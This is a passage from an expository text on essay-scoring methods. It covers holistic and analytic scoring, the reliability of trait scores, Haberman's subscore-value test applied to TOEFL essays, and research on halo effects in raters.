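In Britton's experiment, markers read rapidly, with no discussion or practice together, and each gave one mark out of 20. Their pooled marks were more reliable than those of two examination-board markers who used the board's usual analytic method, and they matched independent judgments of the essays better too. Each marker kept his or her existing standards, so the agreement owed little to training. This suggests that a program that can afford three readers per essay doesn't have to make them think alike. However, pooling reduces validity in another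 way, because an essay that one reader loves and two dislike gets a middling score that doesn't show the disagreement.

### Predicting other writing

In a 1966 study that became a landmark for holistic scoring, Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman tested how well the College Board's English Composition Test measured writing, using each student's pooled essay scores as the standard. The study therefore assumes that the pooled scores are a good measure of writing ability, and it doesn't show that holistic scores predict later performance. It found that multiple-choice questions combined with an essay were a more valid test than either alone, but the essay had some advantage in that comparison because the standard also consisted of essays.

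The reliability of a single essay score limits how well it can predict other measures. Diederich wrote in 1946 that scores for essays on different topics would "never attain a correlation higher than .55". If he was right and .55 is the reliability of one essay as a measure of how a student generally writes, the score's correlation with a perfect measure of that ability can be no higher than .74, the square root of .55. Course grades are imperfect measures, and if their reliability were .80, the limit would fall to about .66, even if grades depended only on writing. With five essays per student, as in the 1966 study, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of .86, which raises the limit against a perfect measure to .93.

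Diederich's limit seems too strict for some groups. In 1951 Douglas Finlayson studied 197 children in their last year at Edinburgh primary schools. He estimated that one essay marked by three people had a reliability of .79, allowing for differences between markers and the children's good and bad days, which corresponds to a ceiling of .89. Finlayson's children were probably more varied than Diederich's University of Chicago students, and scores are more reliable when the writers differ more.

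Actual relationships will be weaker than these ceilings. *The Direct Assessment of Writing Skill* (1983), an ETS review, collected evidence on how essay scores relate to class rank, grades in English courses and instructors' ratings of students' writing. Philip Vernon's 1957 inquiry into selection for British secondary schools recommended judging entrance tests by how pupils were doing three years later. It found that including an essay appreciably improved the examination's predictions, despite unreliable marking.

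ETS's own 1952 study, *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, had been much more pessimistic. It concluded that measurable "ability to write" was "no more than verbal ability", and found nothing else in essays, objective questions or paragraph revision. British researchers who compared essay marks with intelligence tests in the following years thought writing was a distinct ability. But they relied partly on low correlations, and an unreliable essay score correlates weakly with almost anything. Vernon's finding is better evidence, because random error in essay marks can't improve a prediction.

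A score can also predict a student's success in a course without describing the student's writing. In 1996 Tyndall and Kenyon found that a new holistic scale for placing students in English courses at George Washington University seemed to measure a single thing. Carr points out that this may have been something like "EFL Program course level" (EFL stands for English as a foreign language). A student's score might then correctly predict success in the third-level course, but the teacher would not know from it whether to begin with paragraphs or verb tenses.

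### The price of real writing

White's strongest argument is probably that readers need less time to give one score than several and are simpler to train. The Turkish raters found the analytic scale very time-consuming, and one said that scoring became very difficult with more than fifty papers. Large programs have many more than that. In December 1963 the College Board put a 20-minute essay in its English Composition Test for the first time since 1947. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) reports that 145 readers scored about 80,000 essays in the following week, an average of at least 550 each. In a 40-hour week, a reader would have had a little over four minutes per essay, and less if any essay had a second reading.

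The saving mattered a great deal if the alternative was a test with no writing. Godshalk and his colleagues argued that including an essay shows students and teachers that actual writing counts, and Britton's team warned that a test without one would influence what schools taught. The choice of test can also affect who appears able to write. In 1981 White and Leon Thomas published the scores of 10,719 freshmen who entered the California State system in 1977. About 11% of Black students scored in the lowest range on a multiple-choice test of standard English, but Black students' scores on a holistically scored essay followed a roughly normal curve. The comparison shows that a multiple-choice test can't simply stand in for an essay, though it doesn't show which test better predicted the students' college work.

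Holistic scoring is cheap, so it also leaves money for scoring more essays per student. In the German study, replacing one overall judgment with 14 yes-or-no judgments raised reliability only from .69 to .73. Finlayson estimated that a second essay from each child would raise reliability from .79 to .88. His figures accounted for day-to-day variation in each child's performance, but the German figures did not. A program that needs one reliable score per student will usually do better to have readers score a second essay than apply a longer list of criteria.

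## When separate trait scores add information

Programs usually pay for trait scores to learn what the total leaves out, not just to make the total more reliable. Even carefully assigned trait scores can fail to show this. If nearly all students organize their essays about as well as they spell, a teacher learns little more from separate scores for organization and spelling than from one score. And if an essay's organization score is a point below its spelling score, the gap may come only from the readers' inconsistency.

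### Six traits in 930 essays

Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays*, studied 930 essays from the computer-based version of TOEFL, a test of English for foreign applicants to American universities. Each writer had 30 minutes. Half of the writers argued whether studying history and literature is more important than studying science and mathematics, and half discussed the advantages and disadvantages of young children spending a lot of time on sports.

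Each essay already had an overall score from 1 to 6, the average of two readers' holistic scores. Teachers of English as a second language then scored the essays again on development, organization, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar, and mechanics, and each trait received two ratings. The scales had six points for development and organization and five for the other traits. For most of the essays, one group of readers scored development and organization and another group scored the other four traits, so one reader's general impression can't explain why the two sets of scores are correlated.

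The trait scores were strongly correlated. On the history question, development and mechanics correlated at .66. Inconsistent scoring weakens correlations, so the researchers also estimated what this one would be if the readers were perfectly consistent, and got .78. After the same correction, the correlations among development, organization, vocabulary and sentence variety ranged from .90 to .99 across the two questions. The highest was between development and organization on the history question, where perfectly consistent readers would have ranked the essays in almost the same order on both traits.

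Mechanics scores were somewhat distinct from the other trait scores, with corrected correlations of .78 to .87. The scoring program e-rater provides a partial check because it counts errors directly. Its measure of mechanical accuracy correlated at .59 with the readers' mechanics scores but at only .44 to .50 with their other scores. Its measure of grammatical accuracy correlated about equally with all the readers' scores, including grammar, at .34 to .39.

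The sample probably makes the traits look more alike than they would among ordinary test takers. For each question, the researchers drew 200 essays at random and added 265 chosen to cover the whole range of overall scores: 50 at each score from 2 to 6, and 15 at the rare score of 1. This added essays that were weak or strong on nearly every trait. A wider range of overall quality raises the correlations between traits, just as height and shoe size correlate more strongly across a whole school than within one class.

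### Essay length

The overall score correlated more closely with word count than any trait score did, at .89 on the history question and .90 on the sports question. Word count alone explained about 80% of the variation in the readers' overall scores, and scoring programs can also learn to use it as a shortcut. Among Nold and Freedman's Stanford students, length explained only 20%. The TOEFL writers differed far more in their command of English, and someone who struggles to form sentences can't write many of them in half an hour.

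Essay length also correlated with the trait scores, from .88 for development down to .60 for mechanics on the history question. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely two scores are related among essays of equal length. Holding length constant lowered the traits' correlations with the overall score from between .72 and .90 to between .24 and .55. Vocabulary, sentence variety and grammar then had the strongest correlations with the overall score, while the correlation for development fell from .88 to .35 on both questions.

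Lee and colleagues concluded that essay length was largely responsible for the high correlations, and that traits might be more distinct if programs could control length. Part of the effect came from their scoring rules, which required readers to give any essay of fewer than about 90 words a 1 or a 2 on every trait because it contained too little evidence to judge. The shortest essays therefore had flat profiles by definition.

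The drop in the correlations is still weaker evidence for distinct traits than it seems. To earn the top score for development, a writer had to develop at least two points, each with something like an explanation, an example and a conclusion, which takes more words. Removing the effect of length therefore also removes some of what the readers were right to reward.

Adjusting for length also doesn't remove the inconsistency between readers. On the history question, length accounts for about 77% of the variation in development scores, and reader inconsistency accounts for about 12%. Roughly half of the variation left after the adjustment is therefore noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. Some of the drop in correlation from .88 to .35 would have happened even if development and overall quality were the same thing.

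### Writers with uneven profiles

Most of the TOEFL writers had flat profiles, meaning they scored at about the same level on every trait. To find the exceptions, Lee and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model that here assumes one underlying quality drives all six scores. They flagged an essay if, in two separate analyses, its scores departed from the model's predictions at least 40% more than expected. They flagged 61 of the 465 essays on the history question (13%) and 51 of the 465 on the sports question (11%).

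The researchers then sorted the flagged essays into clusters with similar profiles. Two of the clusters from the history question show what an overall score can conceal:

| | Strong content, weak grammar (10 essays) | Strong language, ordinary content (9 essays) |
|---|---|---|
| Development (out of 6) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Organization (out of 6) | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Vocabulary (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Sentence variety (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
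| Grammar (out of 5) | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Mechanics (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Average length in words | 318 | 224 |
| **Overall score (out of 6)** | **4.7** | **4.4** |

A teacher who saw only the overall scores would probably put all nineteen writers in the same class. But the writers in the left column need help with their sentences, and those in the right column write clean English and need to develop their ideas.

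A clustering program will divide any set of essays into as many groups as its user requests, so the existence of clusters proves little. It's more persuasive that some patterns appeared on both questions: strong content with weak grammar, and high scores on everything except mechanics. Strong language with ordinary content appeared only on the history question. Each person wrote only one essay, so the study can't show whether an uneven profile is typical of the writer or specific to that essay.

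### Haberman's test

A subscore is a score for one part of a test. Shelby Haberman's *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008) sets out a standard method for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting. The method compares two estimates of a person's true subscore, which is the average they would get if the measurement could be repeated endlessly. One estimate uses the observed subscore, and the other uses only the total score. If the total gives the better estimate, the subscore isn't worth reporting.

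*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a hypothetical candidate on a real multiple-choice test for future elementary school teachers. She answers 12 of the 30 mathematics questions correctly, when the average is 19.4. Her total for all four subjects is 75, close to the average of 78.6. The mathematics subscore has a reliability of .85, so the best estimate of her true mathematics score from that subscore alone is 85% of the way from the average to her 12, or 13.1. The best estimate from her total is 18.3, because people with nearly average totals usually have nearly average mathematics scores.

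The estimates are far apart, and nobody knows her true score, but we can calculate which kind of estimate is closer across all candidates. The crudest estimate gives every candidate the average score. Its mean squared error is the average squared distance between that score and the candidates' true scores. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is the share of this error that a better estimate removes. It ranges from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (perfect estimates).

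When a subscore is used to estimate its own true score, its PRMSE equals its reliability, which is .85 for mathematics. The total's PRMSE for mathematics is .76, so the mathematics subscore passes. The science subscore fails because its PRMSE is .72 and the total's is .79. The total estimates the true science score better, even though three-quarters of it covers other subjects, because it comes from 120 questions instead of 30 and people who know a lot about one subject tend to know a lot about the others.

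### Mechanics and organization

Lee and colleagues published the variances and covariances this test requires, but they didn't run it on their essays. A variance measures how widely a set of scores is spread, and a covariance measures how much two sets of scores vary together. The calculation for mechanics on the history question has four steps, with the total taken as the sum of the six trait scores.

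1. Find the reliability of the mechanics score. The true scores have a variance of 1.269. The error in one rating has a variance of 0.533, which averaging two ratings cuts in half, to 0.2665. The reliability is 1.269 / (1.269 + 0.2665) = .826.
2. Find the variance of the total. The six true variances add up to 7.726. The fifteen covariances between pairs of traits add up to 17.214 and count twice, so the true variance of the total is 7.726 + 34.428 = 42.154. Error adds 1.445, which gives 43.599.
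3. Find how far true mechanics varies with the total. This is the sum of its covariances with the other five traits and its own variance: 0.963 + 1.001 + 1.087 + 1.136 + 1.071 + 1.269 = 6.527.
4. Find the PRMSE of the total. The formula is the square of the result of step 3, divided by the product of the trait's true variance and the total's variance: 6.527² / (1.269 × 43.599) = 42.60 / 55.33 = .770.

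The mechanics score adds information beyond the total, because its reliability (.83) is higher than the total's PRMSE for mechanics (.77). The organization score doesn't, because its reliability is 1.228 / (1.228 + 0.265) = .823, while the total's PRMSE for organization is 6.911² / (1.228 × 43.599) = 47.76 / 53.54 = .892. Someone who wants to know how well a student organized the essay would do better to use the total than the organization score.

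The same calculation works for the other traits. It also works with the holistic score in place of the total of the six traits, since the PRMSE is then the squared correlation between the trait and the holistic score, divided by the trait's reliability. These are the results for the history question:

| True score to estimate | PRMSE of the trait's own score | PRMSE of the six-trait total | PRMSE of the holistic score |
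|---|---|---|---|
| Development | .88 | .89 | .88 |
| Organization | .82 | .89 | .88 |
| Vocabulary | .91 | .92 | .89 |
| Sentence variety | .89 | .92 | .85 |
| Grammar | .85 | .89 | .81 |
| Mechanics | .83 | .77 | .63 |

Only mechanics outperforms the six-trait total. Four traits outperform the holistic score, development matches it, and organization does clearly worse. The six-trait total is much harder to outperform because it combines twelve ratings of each essay, while the holistic score combines two.

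Whether trait scores add information depends on which scores a program already has. If it has the total of all six trait scores, reporting most of them separately adds little. If it has only a holistic score, separate scores for grammar and mechanics would add information, though less if each essay received more holistic ratings.

On the sports question, mechanics again beat the six-trait total, at .84 against .81. Vocabulary did too, but only by .90 to .89, and it had fallen short by a similar margin on the history question. Differences this small could easily reverse with another sample of 465 essays. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) criticizes Haberman's method more generally for not accounting for how much its sample estimates would vary from one sample to the next.

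The stratified sample also affects these results, since it raises both the reliabilities and the correlations. Subtracting 0.5 from every true variance and covariance roughly imitates a less varied group. Mechanics then passes by a wider margin (.74 against .63) and organization still fails (.73 against .82), so these two results probably don't depend on the sample.

### How much more scoring would help

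A subscore that fails the test can pass if it becomes more reliable. Brennan (2011), in *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores*, derived the same comparison in a different way and expressed the result as how much longer a subtest would have to be to match the total. For an essay trait, a longer subtest means more ratings. By Brennan's formula, organization on the history question would need about 1.8 times as many ratings, so it would need four readers instead of two.

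That assumes the other traits still get two ratings each. If all six traits got more ratings, the total would improve too, and organization wouldn't overtake the total until every trait had five ratings.

Distinctness matters at least as much as reliability. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey in which 16 of 25 operational tests had no subscore that passed, although several of those tests reported subscores anyway. Simulations suggested that, to pass, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below about .85. The TOEFL traits fit this pattern fairly well, even though they are readers' ratings and not sets of questions. Apart from the correlations with mechanics, only one was below .85, the .84 between organization and grammar on the sports question.

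Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut that they also based on simulations:

value added = 1.15 + 0.51*r*<sub>1</sub> − 0.67*r*<sub>2</sub>

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the subscore's reliability and *r*<sub>2</sub> is its corrected correlation with the rest of the test. A result above 1 means the subscore is worth reporting. For mechanics on the history question, *r*<sub>2</sub> is .847, so the result is 1.15 + 0.421 − 0.567 = 1.004. For organization, *r*<sub>2</sub> is .943 and the result is 0.94.

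The shortcut equation agrees with the full test on both traits, but mechanics barely passes. In the full test, the trait's own PRMSE is 1.07 times the total's. Sinharay, Haberman and a colleague have argued that the equation is often inaccurate. According to Wedman and Lyrén's (2015) *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores*, Feinberg and Wainer replied that it is still useful if people report the results with sensible precision. If their practice of rounding to one decimal place applies here, the equation gives exactly 1.0 for mechanics, which doesn't settle the matter. The full calculation takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet, so a program that already has the data has little reason to use the shortcut. It is more useful to a designer who has only rough guesses about a test that doesn't exist yet.

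### Borrowing from the other scores

A program can use both the subscore and the total, which Haberman's test treats as alternatives. An augmented subscore combines a person's score on one part of a test with information from the other parts. In the simplest version, it is a weighted average of the subscore and the total, with weights that depend on how reliable the subscore is and how closely it correlates with the total. The hypothetical teacher candidate's augmented mathematics score is 14.4, between the 13.1 estimated from her mathematics score and the 18.3 estimated from her total.

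Augmentation usually improves accuracy. On the teachers' test, the PRMSE for science is .72 using the science score alone, .79 using the total alone, and .83 using both. According to Wedman and Lyrén, Haberman and Sinharay's rule is that an augmented score is worth having if it closes at least 10% of the gap between the higher of the two separate PRMSEs and a perfect 1.

The TOEFL traits would meet this standard comfortably. On the history question, augmentation would raise the PRMSE from .83 to .88 for mechanics and from .89 to .91 for organization, closing 29% and 19% of the gap to 1. But the augmented organization score would consist mostly of the total, which gets about twice as much weight as the organization score when both are on a common scale.

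Augmentation can make trait scores less useful for diagnosis. Suppose a writer has an average total but scores two points below average on organization. The augmented organization score would be only about 0.6 points below average. This correction is sensible for most writers, because most such gaps are largely error. But for a writer who really is bad at organizing essays, it hides most of the weakness that the trait score was supposed to reveal.

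Sinharay and colleagues acknowledge that the public may not like a reading score that depends partly on writing. They compare such a score to car insurance premiums, which reflect a driver's education and marital status as well as driving experience. The comparison is apt, but it may not reassure the public, since careful drivers can pay more because of statistics about other people.

### The minority that an average can hide

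Haberman's test has a similar weakness. It compares average error, and most students have flat profiles, so it can reject a trait score that matters a great deal to a few of them. Suppose that 90 of 100 students have flat profiles and 10 have uneven ones. The organization score is typically off by 0.6 points for everyone, while the total is typically off by 0.3 points for the students with flat profiles and 1.5 points for the others. The mean squared error is 0.36 for the organization score and 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.31 for the total. The organization score therefore fails the test, even though it is much more accurate for the ten students who most need a diagnosis.

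Rios (2016) demonstrated this effect with simulated test takers in *Identifying Examinees Who Possess Distinct and Reliable Subscores*. Most had a single underlying ability, and a minority had abilities that differed across parts of the test. Even when the minority made up 30% of the group and its subscores always passed Haberman's test when analyzed separately, the whole group's subscores passed in at most 3% of the simulations.

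Rios then looked for such people by measuring how unusual each person's combination of subscores was, and tested the flagged group separately. Among 8,803 people who took a real high-stakes test, the method flagged 6.57%, and their subscores passed. This is weaker evidence for trait scores than it seems, because in simulations the method also flagged 5% of people who had only one underlying ability, so most of the 6.57% could be false alarms. It also missed between 39% and 87% of the people it was meant to find.

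The flagged group's success on Haberman's test is weak evidence too. Selecting people because their subscores differ guarantees that the group's subscores will look distinct, whether the differences are real or due to chance. In Rios's simulations, the subscores of flagged people passed nearly every time, even in conditions where the subscores of people with truly uneven abilities should not have passed.

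The 13% and 11% of TOEFL writers with uneven profiles raise the same difficulty, because Lee and colleagues identified them from the scores in question. The test of an uneven profile is whether it reappears in new scores. Sinharay and colleagues tried this by splitting the mathematics and science questions from the teachers' test into three similar short forms, each with ten questions per subject. On one form, 384 candidates looked strong in mathematics and weak in science. On each of the other two forms, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Of 373 candidates with the opposite pattern, about half did better in science the next time. Mathematics was the easier subject on these forms, which partly explains the difference. A school that had assigned extra lessons based on the first form would have wasted many of them.

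The published TOEFL variances can be used to estimate the reliability of a gap between two trait scores, meaning how much of the gap would remain if new readers scored the essay. For the gap between development and organization, the reliability is about .05 on the history question and .22 on the sports question. If a report showed a history essay's organization a full point further behind its development than usual, new readers would on average put it only about a twentieth of a point further behind, so a teacher should ignore the gap.

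The gap between development and mechanics is far more reliable, at .55 on the history question and .46 on the sports question. These values are still too low for an important decision about one student, but about half of such a gap would reappear.

Lee and colleagues suggested combining the six traits into content, language and mechanics, which helps. With development and organization combined as content, and vocabulary, sentence variety and grammar combined as language, the gap between content and language has a reliability of about .55 on the history question and .51 on the sports question. The combined scores also compare better with the six-trait total than the separate traits do. Content passes Haberman's test on the history question, at .92 against .89, and just misses on the sports question, at .90 against .91. Language ties on the history question and narrowly passes on the sports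 question. The three scores preserve most of the differences that readers could detect consistently, including the contrast between the nineteen writers in the two clusters.

However, new readers can only confirm that an essay is uneven. Finding out whether a student's grammar is regularly weaker than their ideas requires scoring a second essay by that student on a different question, which Lee and colleagues recommended for future research.

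## Why trait scores from one reader look alike

On the TOEFL essays, scores for development, organization, vocabulary and sentence variety were so highly correlated that they could almost have been one score. The skills themselves might be correlated, since people who read and write a lot tend to improve at all of them at once. Or readers might decide early on that an essay is good and then score it generously on every trait. A better scoring method might reveal weaknesses that the current scores miss if the readers are the cause, but no method will separate skills that really do develop together.

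Lee and colleagues mostly had different readers score content and language, but the same people scored both development and organization.

### True and illusory halo

Researchers call the overlap between skills "true halo" when it is real and "illusory halo" when readers add it. The word "halo" goes back to 1920, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote that ratings of people's separate qualities took on "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole". "Halo effect" on its own usually means illusory halo.

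Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, describe several ways a halo effect can arise. A reader may let a general impression of the essay, or one striking feature such as neat handwriting, guide every score. A reader may also be tired or unsure how the rubric distinguishes one trait from another.

A correlation between trait scores can't show how much of it comes from a real link between the skills and how much from the reader's general impression. Suppose that scores for ideas and organization correlate at .70 in two schools. In one school, pupils with good ideas really do organize them well. In the other, the two skills correlate at only .40, and the readers' general impressions supply the rest. Random inconsistency in scoring also lowers correlations. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990)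 discusses studies in which the observed overlap was smaller than the true overlap. Trait scores can therefore look distinct even when a general impression has influenced them.

Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotaped performances that differed widely in how strongly the performers' qualities were actually correlated. Only extreme differences between the sets reliably changed the correlations between the viewers' ratings. If that holds for essays, we can infer little about the writing from a high correlation between trait scores. In 1993 Murphy and two colleagues concluded that in most working rating programs nobody could separate true halo, where the qualities really are related, from illusory halo, which comes from the rater. Experimenters can do better, because they can change who gives the scores or what is in the essays.

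### A separate reader for each trait

*Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) compared raters who scored one trait with raters who scored all four. Six groups of 40 raters scored the same 2,000 essays, written for a seventh-grade explanatory prompt. Four groups were specialists, who each scored one trait: development, organization, voice, or conventions such as spelling and grammar. The fifth group were generalists, who scored all four traits, and the sixth gave holistic scores. Two raters from each group scored each essay from 0 to 3, and the researchers added their scores together. An organization specialist's opinion of an essay could not affect its voice score, because a different person gave that score.

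| Pair of traits | Correlation, specialists | Correlation, generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Organization and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organization and conventions | .52 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

The generalists' correlations are higher in every row, by .12 to .17. Lai and colleagues didn't assign raters to groups at random, so another difference between the groups, such as the generalists' greater age, could in principle explain this. But the extra similarity appears only when the same people give both scores. When we compare the generalists' score for one trait with the specialists' score for a different trait, the correlations average .52, almost the same as the .54 among the specialists.

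After the usual correction for inconsistent scoring, the correlation between organization and voice is .96 for the specialists' scores but 1.24 for the generalists', which is above the maximum possible value of 1. The correction assumes that a rater's errors on one trait are unrelated to the same rater's errors on another, but a generalist who overrated an essay's organization tended to overrate its voice too.

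But most of the overlap remained among the specialists' scores. Lai and colleagues compared several statistical models of the specialists' and holistic scores and concluded that, at best, two qualities were distinguishable, conventions and everything else. These two correlated at .85, and in a model that gave each trait its own factor, organization and voice correlated at .99.

The published correlations also allow a rough version of Haberman's test. With the four specialist scores on a common scale, conventions passes (.71 against .62 for the total), but organization (.67 against .81), voice (.64 against .83) and development (.67 against .72) fail. Mechanics also passed on the TOEFL essays, where the readers weren't specialists. Removing the generalists' halo made the traits look more distinct, but most still weren't worth reporting separately.

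Lai and colleagues fitted a model that divides each score into a part due to the trait, a part due to the scoring method and random error. They expected the method part to capture the generalists' halo, and were puzzled to find a method part among the specialists as well. The two groups' method parts correlated at .91. My guess is that the method part reflects general writing quality, which raises all four scores whoever gives them, and which the model can't easily separate from a method effect. If so, the model overstates illusory halo. But the method part might also include something that sways all readers, specialists included, in the same direction.

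### Errors planted in essays

If bad spelling lowers everyone's opinion of an argument, a specialist in ideas and a specialist in organization will both mark down a badly spelled essay, and their scores will look alike. Comparing groups of raters can't expose a bias they all share. Researchers can find it by changing one quality of an essay and leaving the rest alone.

In two experiments in the 1960s, Dale Scannell and Jon Marshall asked students and teachers to grade a history essay on its content only. Versions with more than three spelling errors per 100 words got lower grades, though the content was identical. Using a rubric doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a 2010 study by Rezaei and Lovorn, raters with a rubric gave good content scores to a cleanly written text that didn't address the required content, and low content scores to an error-filled text that addressed it.

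Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) ran a more detailed experiment in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, with 51 trainee English teachers in Germany and Switzerland. The essays were by secondary-school students who had studied English for five years. The researchers made two versions of each essay, the first with about one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and the second with seven. Each trainee read four essays, two of them with many errors, and gave each an overall score and then seven trait scores on four-point scales.

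The errors lowered the average score for spelling and punctuation from 3.18 to 1.78, as they should have. They also lowered the scores for grammar (by 0.58), vocabulary (0.43), paragraph organization (0.32), task completion (0.29) and support of arguments (0.20). The score for the introduction and conclusion fell by 0.17, which could have been chance. The drops for grammar and vocabulary are the least convincing evidence of halo, because a missing full stop is arguably a grammatical mistake and a misspelled word may suggest a weak vocabulary. The drop for support of arguments is harder to excuse, since both versions made the same arguments with the same examples.

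Readers may also let their impression of an essay affect how they judge its writer. In *Modeling Student Evaluations of Writing and Authors* (Roscoe, Wilson and colleagues, 2020), 70 American undergraduates rated four essays on eight qualities of the writing and eight qualities of its author. The essays contained mechanical errors, muddled reasoning, both or neither. The ratings of the writing formed a single cluster, which also included ratings of the author's intelligence and knowledge. In an earlier analysis of the same data, students also rated writers lower on traits such as kindness and generosity when their essays contained errors. The students had no training or rubric, so trained raters would probably separate these judgments better.

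Experiments of this kind use few essays, and the researchers choose which quality to alter. Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, instead used 35 unaltered stories by sixth-graders learning English. They had 200 trainee teachers score four stories each on nine criteria, and compared the results with scores from intensively trained experts. If trainees' coherence scores varied with the experts' spelling scores among stories the experts rated equally coherent, spelling had probably influenced how the trainees judged coherence. Spelling and vocabulary had the most influence on scores for other criteria, and punctuation had some. The trainees' scores for grammatical correctness depended more on other criteria than on the experts' scores for it. The method assumes that the experts' scores are free of halo, which is hard to verify.

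The halo effect can also run from content to language. Trüb and colleagues report that *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues, 2025) found that an essay's language quality affected its scores for structure and content, and that its content quality affected its scores for language and structure.

### Models that look for halo raters

Testing programs rarely have specialist raters or essays altered for research, so some researchers look for halo in ordinary scores. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, start from a standard model in which a score depends on the writer's ability, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. Criteria usually differ in difficulty. On one set of essays from TestDaF, a German test for foreign university applicants, high scores were hardest to get for describing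 information and easiest for structure. A rater who judges the two separately should therefore give lower scores for description than for structure, on average.

Jin and Chiu's model also allows for halo raters, who score as if every criterion were equally difficult. It estimates the probability that a rater is one by comparing how well the halo and ordinary patterns fit that rater's scores. Equal scores for structure and description on one essay don't show that a rater is a halo rater, but equal scores on thirty essays scored by the same person suggest it. In simulations, the model classified more than 99% of raters correctly.

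Eckes and Jin applied the model to real TestDaF scores. Among 18 raters who used three criteria, only one looked like a possible halo rater, with a probability of .74 and a very large margin of error. Among 12 raters who used nine criteria, three had probabilities of .95 or higher. But the model fitted the scores no better than the standard model without halo raters, and using it changed the writers' ranks by about one place on average. The raters scored only 36 essays each on average in the first group and 30 in the second, whereas a rater in a typical TestDaF examination scores at least 63, so the model had little data on each rater.

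The model also depends on the criteria differing in difficulty. If they are all equally hard, even careful raters will give similar scores across them, and the model can't distinguish a halo rater from them. The model can also miss a rater who always scores description one point below structure, because that rater's averages look normal. If the same feature influences all the raters, none of them will stand out. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) extends this approach with raters' onscreen scoring times.

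### Remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to have a different reader for each trait. With four traits and two readers for each, every essay needs eight readings instead of two. Lai and colleagues note that having one rater score all the traits is cheaper and more common. Separate readers also don't remove biases that readers share. In Scannell and Marshall's experiments, people asked to judge only content still reacted to spelling.

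A program that can have each essay read eight times might do better with eight generalists than with two specialists per trait. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of eight generalists in Lai and colleagues' study would have a reliability of .84 to .88 on each trait, compared with .64 to .71 for two specialists, because averaging would mostly cancel out each generalist's private impression. After correction for inconsistency, the two groups' scores for the same trait correlated at .96 to 1.02, so the generalists as a group seem to have ranked essays on each trait much as the specialists did. But each reading takes a generalist longer, because it requires four scores.

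A reader can also score every essay on one trait before starting on the next. This needs fewer people but just as many readings, and readers may remember what they thought of an essay the first time. Leaving a week or more between rounds and shuffling the essays should help.

Changing the order of the criteria onscreen takes almost no effort. In one experiment, 11 newly trained Korean raters scored 30 essays for content, organization, vocabulary and language use, in that order, in reverse and in random order. They saw one criterion at a time and couldn't go back. An index of how clearly they distinguished the criteria by difficulty was 4.7 in the standard order, 4.4 in reverse and 6.4 in random order. Both fixed orders put similar criteria next to each other, such as content and organization, so an impression could easily carry over from one to the next. But the benefit of random order was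 small. The average scores for the four criteria stayed within about half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, and four raters showed signs of halo in the standard order, two in reverse and three in random order.

Warning raters takes even less effort. Jansen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 66 trainee teachers. Thirty first read that, according to research, spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments of text quality. The other 36 read a general reminder to judge "in a balanced and fair way". The table shows how far planted errors lowered each group's scores on the four-point scales.

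| Quality scored | Drop after general reminder | Drop after warning |
|---|---|---|
| Support of arguments | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Vocabulary | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Task completion | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Paragraph organization | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Grammar | 0.85 | 0.72 |

(The published table of averages seems to have two column headings swapped. These figures correct for that, because only then do they match the reported significance tests.)

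The warning nearly eliminated the effect on support of arguments but barely reduced the effect on paragraph organization. Jansen and colleagues also report significant improvements for vocabulary and task completion, but they used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. With ordinary two-sided tests, only the improvement for support of arguments would be significant. The warning mentioned only spelling, so there is no reason to expect it to reduce halo from a rich vocabulary or a strong opening. The participants were trainees who scored four essays immediately after reading the warning, and a reader on the third day of a scoring session may have forgotten it.

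A program can also stop reporting trait scores. The digital TestDaF uses a holistic rubric, which Eckes and Jin say minimizes halo effects by design. It does so only because there are no separate scores to resemble each other, and a reader's reaction to spelling can still affect the single score.

### What a trait label shows

A label such as "organization" on a score report names what the reader was supposed to judge, but it doesn't show that the reader judged organization separately from everything else. If a student gets a 3 on all four traits from one reader, the writing may be equally good on each trait, or the reader may have given one overall judgment four times. The difference matters to a teacher because, as Jansen and colleagues point out, a student whose real problem is spelling may be told to work on her arguments.

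An uneven profile is less likely to come from the halo effect, since a reader who gives 4 for ideas and 2 for grammar has not let a general impression decide both scores. The gap may still come from inconsistent scoring, so it is worth having a second reader score the essay before anyone acts on it.

The same doubt applies to research that uses trait scores. In Li and Ng's corpus, the same readers gave each essay all of its scores, so their general impressions may have contributed to the correlations that the regression weights are based on. The doubt also applies to scores from a language model that rates several traits at once.

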